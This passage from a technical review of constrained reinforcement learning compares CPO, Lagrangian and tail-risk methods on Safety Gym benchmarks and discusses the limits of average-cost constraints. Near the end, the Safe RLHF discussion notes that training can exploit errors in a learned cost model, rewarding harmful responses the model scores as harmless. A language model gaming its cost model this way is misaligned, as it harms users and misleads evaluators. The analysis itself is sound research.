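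Because the linear approximations can be wrong, a line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost and divergence satisfy their constraints. These estimates come from the old policy's data, so the line search can't detect errors caused by the new policy visiting different states.

When no feasible update exists, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, show that this can keep the agent from learning the best policy when the limit is zero. In their example, the agent earns its reward by entering a state where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. An agent that sometimes takes the unsafe action can reduce its cost by entering less often, and under idealised CPO updates it never becomes more likely to enter. If it initially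 enters 10% of the time, it never earns more than 10% of the best return. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward.

The last component of CPO is a safety margin called cost shaping. Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability to the cost. The agent therefore incurs a cost for approaching an unsafe state as well as for entering one.

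### What the guarantee is worth

If the current policy is feasible and CPO solves its update exactly, before the straight-line approximations, the next policy costs at most

d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)²

If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. Here, ε = 1 means that in some state the new policy's choice of action adds one unit of expected cost. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. With Achiam and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,600 and the highest possible total is 200.

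Taking smaller steps reduces the permitted excess only slowly. With ε held at 1, reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller. In practice ε tends to shrink with the step, but it is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only the average divergence, so the new policy may still behave very differently in a state that the old one rarely visited.

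The theorem helps explain why small steps are safer and why long horizons make prediction harder. It does not guarantee that any particular policy is safe to run, and it doesn't cover the sampling errors that the practical algorithm adds. Whether CPO keeps the cost near the limit therefore has to be tested in experiments.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather, with three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. Circle is the running task from the fixed-penalty tests, and the humanoid was tested only on this task. In Gather, the robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple and a cost of 1 for each bomb, with a cost limit of 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant. Results are averages over 5 seeds (independent training runs) for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

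The baseline was the early form of TRPO-Lagrangian, with the same trust region and line search as CPO. CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five environments, and almost exactly with the point mass, while the baseline often exceeded it during training. CPO's better control of cost did not generally reduce its return.

Two details qualify this result. Except in Point-Gather, the main comparison used the shaped cost, which the algorithms were constraining, and not the true cost. The researchers also tried only two learning rates for the competing algorithm's multiplier. In a separate test on the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed most of the remaining error.

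### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Safety Gym. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point (which turns and drives), Car (which has two driven wheels) and the four-legged Doggo. They must reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box, while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's cost, which is limited to 25 per 1,000 steps.

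Ray and colleagues measured three things: the final return, the final cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. They divided each by the result for PPO without a constraint. For the final cost, they compared only the excess over the limit, so a violation of 0 means that the policy met the limit and 1 means that it exceeded it by as much as PPO did. The averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds each, were:

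| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

In an environment where PPO incurs a cost of 100 per episode, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to a cost of about 69. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the return. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its limit below every agent that meets it, so under their rule CPO's higher return doesn't improve its ranking against agents that meet the limit.

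Meeting the limit on Doggo meant little, because PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian learned almost nothing useful, with normalised returns of 0.0 and 0.054. CPO had a return of 0.552, but its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than with no constraint.

### Why the two results disagree

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that their environments are harder than those used in 2017. This is plausible because CPO relies on predicting how each update will affect cost, so if its predictions keep being wrong, the cost can stay too high. A learned multiplier, by contrast, keeps rising until the measured cost falls, whatever the source of the error.

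The 2019 version of CPO also omitted cost shaping. That probably increased the violations, but they were small without shaping in the 2017 tests, so the omission seems unlikely to explain an excess of 59%. Tuning could matter more, because Ray and colleagues set the hyperparameters by hand and warn that their scores may not show the best that each type of algorithm can do. Unfamiliarity with CPO is an unlikely explanation, since Achiam co-wrote both papers.

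The smaller amount of data per update might also have contributed. Each update used 30 episodes for Point and Car, compared with 200 for Ant-Circle in 2017, and the random layouts make episode costs more variable. Noisy cost estimates are a particular problem for an algorithm that recalculates its multiplier from each batch.

### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have repeated the comparison on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian for 10 million steps with five seeds. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, trained CPO for only 1 million steps on Ant and Hopper and 3 million on the other tasks below. Both used a limit of 25. Each cell gives the return, then the cost:

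| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps | CPO, 10 million steps | CPO, 1 or 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3134, 24.3 | 3056, 19.6 | 2369, 35.2 |
| Humanoid | 6415, 25.5 | 6213, 18.3 | 5393, 1.7 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1639, 28.1 | 1105, 61.1 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 | 7.1, 19.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 | 12.1, 29.6 |
| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 | 12.0, 31.1 |
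| CarButton | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.9, 33.3 | not run |

With 10 million steps, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian perform much more similarly than they did in 2019. CPO exceeded the limit on four of these seven tasks, usually by a small amount, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on three, by even less. Neither consistently earned more reward. Belouadah and colleagues used only 20 episodes per update, which is evidence against small batches being the main reason for CPO's poor results in 2019. Those results may instead be due to implementation, tuning, or the greater difficulty of the 2019 tasks, which included the Doggo robot and densely cluttered layouts.

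The last column shows how much the number of training steps matters. CPO exceeded the limit on six of the eight tasks that Liu, Zhang and Cong tested, but they caution that CPO may need more steps to stabilise. On Hopper, its cost was 61.1 after 1 million steps, compared with 28.1 after 10 million in the other study.

The Lagrangian methods do not always meet the limit either. In *SteinGate* (2026), PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above it for long periods, while CPO's cost was close to or above it. Wagner and colleagues report that at a limit of zero, CPO often ends with a low cost and a poor reward, and that the Lagrangian methods are very sensitive to their settings. Therefore, neither the 2017 ranking nor the 2019 ranking holds in general.

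C-TRPO, a newer algorithm, reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, it still exceeded the cost limit, with costs of 34.8 on CarButton and 28.9 on PointButton, presumably because it has to estimate which policies are safe. Their own algorithm, CSPO, is a primal-dual method that adds an extra penalty while the cost is over the limit. The penalty is stronger where changing the weights has little effect on cost. After a violation on Ant, CSPO took about 5 rounds of training on average to return below the limit, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO also met the limit on all nine tasks. However, one of its settings differed between running and navigation tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian kept the same multiplier settings throughout.

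*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million steps per run. The methods included PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version, but not CPO. No method was best across all tasks.

### Choosing an algorithm

If the model is small and its probabilities are known, the linear program gives the exact answer and these methods are unnecessary. For a neural network trained in simulation, PPO-Lagrangian is a sensible starting point. It is simpler than CPO, which needs a second-order calculation and a line search at each update, and recent results give little reason to do that extra work. The designer will probably need to tune the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Belouadah and colleagues found that a high starting value often made PPO-Lagrangian too cautious,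 while a low one could lead to long violations.

PID control is worth trying if the cost oscillates, but it also needs tuning for each task. In the same tests, PPO with a PID multiplier did well on Ant and Humanoid but earned a reward of only 6.4 on PointGoal, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary version.

When experience is hard to collect, an off-policy method may be a better choice because it stores old data and learns from them repeatedly. Liu, Zhang and Cong's version of SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, ended below the limit on all eight of their tasks and got more reward than CPO on each, with the same number of steps.

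Achiam and colleagues designed CPO for training on real equipment, where a violation does the most harm, but CPO's record is not good enough to rely on it alone. More fundamentally, Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that do not store past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. If a single violation is unacceptable, the designer should train in simulation or add a separate safeguard that can block dangerous actions.

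### What to report

A comparison needs to report at least the final return, the final cost, the cost rate and the number of seeds. Return and cost need to be read together, as the Doggo results show. The cost rate measures cost during training, which the final figures leave out. In Safety Gym, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes had an average cost of 25, which is equal to the limit.

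Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate because it counts every unsafe step and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that it can hide instability, because a run that alternates between episode costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. It can also hide a dangerous start if the run is very long. Reporting the total cost as well makes clear that a low rate can still mean many unsafe steps. For example, a Doggo run of 100 million steps at a rate of 0.025 contains 2.5 million of them.

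Three seeds are probably too few. Tomilin and colleagues, who used ten, found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Even with five seeds, PPO-Lagrangian's return on Hopper was 607 with an interval of ±475. Variation between episodes matters too. In Liu, Zhang and Cong's tests on CarGoal, CPO's cost averaged 29.6 with a standard deviation of 108.5, so some episodes must have been far worse than the average.

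Intervals also help in judging results close to the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 25.5 on Humanoid fails a strict test against a limit of 25, but its interval of ±0.7 includes the limit. An algorithm that steers the cost towards exactly 25 will often end slightly above it by chance. A designer who needs the final policy to pass should train with a somewhat lower limit, then test the policy against the original limit in fresh episodes.

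## Judging whether a policy that meets its limit is safe

A policy that meets its limit keeps the expected total of whatever the designer chose to count at an acceptable level. How much safety that provides depends on the reasons for stating safety as a limit. Ray and colleagues gave theirs in 2019, when they proposed constraints as the standard formalism. Safety engineers prevent harm by keeping a system away from hazards, which is already a constraint on its behaviour. A designer who puts a penalty in the reward cannot check before training whether its size will produce the required level of safety, whereas a limit states the requirement directly. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, marked by the limit, beyond which reducing the total further does not make the system meaningfully safer.

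Ray and colleagues considered other definitions of safety inadequate. Limiting the variance of the return, for example, mixes up safety with task performance. Calling an agent safe if it can reverse every mistake rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

These are good reasons to specify safety and the task separately, but weaker reasons to limit an expected total. Ray and colleagues themselves mention alternatives, including limits on the probability of a high total, on the worst outcomes, and on each state.

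### Rare disasters under an average limit

Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode. One policy has a cost of 25 in every episode. Another has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and no cost in the rest. Both average 25, so both are feasible, and a CMDP does not distinguish between them.

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost C may exceed a threshold ℓ:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest threshold at which a policy meets the chance constraint for a given ε. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. With ε = 1/40, the steady policy has a CVaR of 25 and the erratic one has a CVaR of 1,000. Both policies meet a chance constraint with the same ε and a threshold of 25, and the erratic one would still meet it if its bad episode cost a million. A limit on CVaR is stricter, because any policy that meets it also meets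 the chance constraint with the same ε and threshold.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that a limit on average cost only weakly restricts the tail. If costs are never negative, a limit of d on the mean allows a CVaR (the mean cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes) of up to d/ε. For d = 25 and ε = 1/40 that is 1,000, so the erratic policy is the worst case the limit allows. The paper's algorithm updates the multiplier from the CVaR of recent episodes instead of the mean, and had the lowest cost on 7 of 10 Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

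Estimating a tail takes a lot of data. If the permitted share of violations is 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains about two that matter. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, get around this by using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²)

Setting t = ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

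μ + σ√(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ

For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. The algorithm, called Canary, enforces this condition with CPO's trust region. CPO can only predict quantities that are sums of per-step terms, and a variance is not such a sum. Tangri and Calliess therefore add the running cost y to the state. A step with cost c then raises the squared total by c² + 2yc, and these increases sum to the final squared total.

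They tested Canary on a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot avoiding hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). They allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the threshold. CPO constrained this share directly, and CVaR-CPO constrained CVaR. The table gives the share of episodes that exceeded the threshold, then the reward, averaged over 30 seeds and the second half of training.

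| Task | Canary | CPO | CVaR-CPO | PPO, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, 81 | 3.0%, 203 | 3.8%, 123 | 69.4%, 1321 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, 4.0 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 51.2%, 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, 0.67 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Canary was the only method that averaged clearly below 2% on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the threshold in 87% of runs, the same share as Canary, and earned a higher average reward.

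The results also aren't a guarantee, because no run of Canary on EcoAnt or PointGoal satisfied the Cantelli condition. Violations were still rare because Cantelli's inequality gives a bound far above the actual violation rate for the cost distributions that arose. Assuming normally distributed costs would have been a much worse mistake, understating the violation rate on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million.

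Canary's statistical advantage depends on costs being common. If most episodes have no cost, as is usual with serious accidents, the mean and variance depend on the same few episodes as the tail does.

The same shortage of data makes it hard to test the final policy. To show with 95% confidence that at most 2% of episodes exceed the threshold, a tester needs about 150 episodes in a row that stay within it. Showing that at most one in 1,000 episodes exceeds it takes about 3,000 such episodes in a row.

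### A budget for the run or a limit at each step

A limit on the total suits quantities that accumulate, such as energy use. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that preventing accidents calls for a limit at every step. Under a total limit, a car that drives carefully for most of a trip can use up its whole allowance at one junction.

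Sun, Kim and How (2020) point out in *FISAR* that a CMDP can express a rule that must hold at every step. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to each step that breaks the rule and sets the limit on the total cost to zero. They add that rules for individual steps cannot express a limit on the total cost of a run, because the designer cannot divide that limit among the steps in advance. For example, a video-game character that can survive a certain number of hits may take them at any time.

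If costs are never negative, a limit of zero by definition forbids any event that incurs a cost. However, a policy that meets this limit is hard to find. Many methods and proofs assume that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), which is impossible when the limit is zero.

If some policy has return J₀ and is below the limit by a margin ζ, the optimal multiplier is at most (J* − J₀)/ζ, where J* is the best feasible return. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this result to bound the loss of reward. When the limit is zero, ζ is zero and the bound on the multiplier no longer applies.

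A finite multiplier may still be enough to enforce a limit of zero. For the two-state robot with this limit, any multiplier above 26 makes always working slowly the best policy. But the ordinary update can never lower the multiplier when the limit is zero, because the cost is never below the limit, so a high penalty learned from early mistakes stays high. If a neural network keeps even a small probability of unsafe actions, it continues to incur costs, and the multiplier grows until the reward hardly matters.

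Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that with limits close to zero, agents often either fail to improve or end with a cost above zero. Over thousands of steps, an agent can easily violate a constraint, and it is hard to work out which action caused the violation. Blocking actions that are unsafe at the current step isn't enough either, because a car can be at a permitted distance from an obstacle and already be going too fast to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states where the policy will keep satisfying them.

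The remedy in the 2022 evaluation limits the expected discounted future cost at every state the agent visits, and the researchers set this limit to 0.1 in all their tasks. The constraint makes the agent account for future costs, but a limit of 0.1 still permits a 10% chance of an accident at the next step if no later costs follow. The method also relies on a network's prediction of future costs.

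*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) drops the cost total. Its method learns how close a run will come to failure at its worst moment, and uses this to cap the value that the agent can gain from the task. In theory, the method converges to a policy that stays safe at all times from any state where this is possible. In tests with neural networks, violations were near zero.

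### Haviv's objection: limits at later states

An expected total also averages over the situations the agent might end up in. Suppose a delivery robot reaches an icy road in 10% of its runs, each crash adds 1 to the total, and the limit on the expected total is 0.1. If the robot never crashes anywhere else, it can crash every time it reaches the ice and still meet the limit. If driving fast on ice earns more reward, the optimal policy will do this, even though the robot could avoid the crash by slowing down.

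*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) calls this behaviour stochastic self-destruction. In its example, the limit is 5, and in half of all runs the optimal policy reaches a point where it chooses an action with an expected cost of 8, even though another available action would have met the limit.

The objection goes back to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996), where the example involves the opposite mistake, a limit that becomes too strict. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) sets out the objection in full. In its example, a process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it receives no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between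 rewards of 10 and 20 per step. Choosing 20 leads to bad states 10% of the time.

An agent that started at y would take the reward of 20, because 10% is within the limit. An agent that started earlier is not allowed to, because the overall average would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. At y, it therefore has to accept half the reward because of a misfortune that can no longer happen. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

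Chong and colleagues first show that a version of the principle still holds if the limit changes during the process. The unlucky region accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. Dividing the remaining 2.5 points by the 0.5 probability of reaching y gives a limit of 5% there, and the original plan is optimal under that limit. They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv. Changing the limit also offers no protection on the icy road, where the same calculation gives a limit of 1 and so permits a crash with probability 1.

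Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, also carry the remaining risk budget forward. In their example, a person wins a lottery with probability 0.1 and wants to keep the chance of bankruptcy below 0.3. Squandering the prize makes bankruptcy certain, while saving after a loss leaves a risk of 0.2. A plan to squander after a win and save after a loss has an overall risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit. Chow and Pavone give saving in both cases as the optimum, with a satisfaction of 12. But the plan to squander after a win yields 14, so keeping track of the budget does not prevent a plan that makes bankruptcy certain for a winner.

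Haviv proposes applying the limit to every run instead of the average over runs. This rules out squandering the prize, but in his example it leaves no feasible policy, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the consequences of decisions. They would exempt the unlucky region and apply the limit separately to each region that the agent can choose. The agent at y may then take the reward of 20.

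Whether this is an improvement depends on what the limit is for. If 12.5% was the most the public would accept overall, the exemption violates the limit, because the true average rises to 15%. If the limit was meant to govern the agent's choices, the exemption is reasonable. The exemption also requires the designer to know which outcomes the agent can't influence, which is much harder with a neural network and a camera than in an example with three regions.

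*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the strictest approach, requiring a policy to meet the limit as if the process restarted after every history it can reach. This would stop the robot from crashing on the ice. An optimal policy may depend on the whole history, and writing out such a policy takes space that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proposed algorithm avoids this by computing action probabilities only for the history that occurs. The restart condition would presumably still fail in Haviv's unlucky region, where no action can meet the limit.

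### Damage during training

A model-free agent has no model of how its surroundings respond, so it learns that an action is dangerous by taking that action or a similar one. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 times, the agent will take it about 1,000 times on average before the first accident. The final policy may be safe only because the agent learned from accidents under earlier policies.

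Researchers often limit their safety claims. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues aim to learn a safe final policy. They do not try to prevent every violation during learning, which they say depends on a known model or a carefully designed safety function. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total violation over all episodes and states that this does not imply safety in each episode during learning.

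In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) try to keep every policy within the limit during training. They start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit, then assign each state a cost budget using a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. The starting state's budget may not exceed the overall limit. In each state, a new policy's immediate cost plus the expected budget of the next state may not exceed the current state's budget. A policy that satisfies this condition in every state therefore meets the limit over the whole run.

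The method distributes the part of the limit that the baseline does not use, which leaves room for improvement. If the limit is 25, the baseline uses 5 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, dividing the remaining 20 equally allows an extra 0.02 per step. A baseline that uses the full limit leaves nothing to distribute. The proof that the method finds an optimal policy requires a baseline that is close to optimal and leaves some of the limit unused, which is difficult to verify.

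This seems a better basis for learning on real equipment than a multiplier that adjusts after damage has occurred. But someone still has to supply the baseline, and in large problems a network has to estimate the budgets. The guarantee also covers only the expected cost.

### Whether the cost function is right

All these methods assume that the cost function counts the right events. Ray and colleagues describe critics of constrained reinforcement learning who point out that designers make mistakes in cost functions just as they do in reward functions. According to these critics, constraints only move the alignment problem, getting an agent to do what its user intends, from the reward function to the cost function.

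Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent its costs by the same methods they use to teach rewards. They also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it shouldn't makes safety requirements easier to learn and transfer. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both. The rule itself plausibly transfers, but a network that has learned to recognise such collisions from one robot's sensors may still fail on another robot.

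Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, argue that a cost based on the current state and action can miss side effects that depend on the whole run. For instance, driving over a lawn once may do no harm, but doing it every day kills the grass. Their method uses complete runs with labels such as mild, moderate or severe, which people find easier to provide than numerical costs. A neural network learns to predict the label, and a multiplier for each category keeps the predicted share of runs in that category within a limit.

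Low and colleagues report that their method satisfied complex constraints of this kind in various simulated tasks. Designers can also retrain the classifier when they discover a new side effect, without changing the reward, which supports the case for keeping the two separate. But the training examples came from a policy that had learned the task with no safety constraint, so in the real world the side effects would have to happen before the agent could learn to avoid them.

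Language models are a harder test, because harm in a conversation is difficult to define. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then fine-tuned a language model using PPO with a learned multiplier. After three rounds, human evaluators found the model both more helpful and less harmful than before. This is good evidence that a model can learn a cost from human judgements separately from a reward.

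The limit has the same weakness as other average limits, and negative costs add another. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score, so a very harmless response can offset a harmful one in the average. Keswani and colleagues' bound on the tail no longer applies, because it holds only when costs are never negative.

Optimisation can also exploit errors in a learned cost. Training rewards any helpful response that the cost model scores as harmless, even if the response is harmful. The multiplier cannot correct this, because it is adjusted using the same scores. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues collected new human judgements on the latest model's responses, from which the cost model can learn about such cases. An evaluator should likewise have people judge new responses from the finished model, rather than rely on the scores of the cost model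 used to train it.
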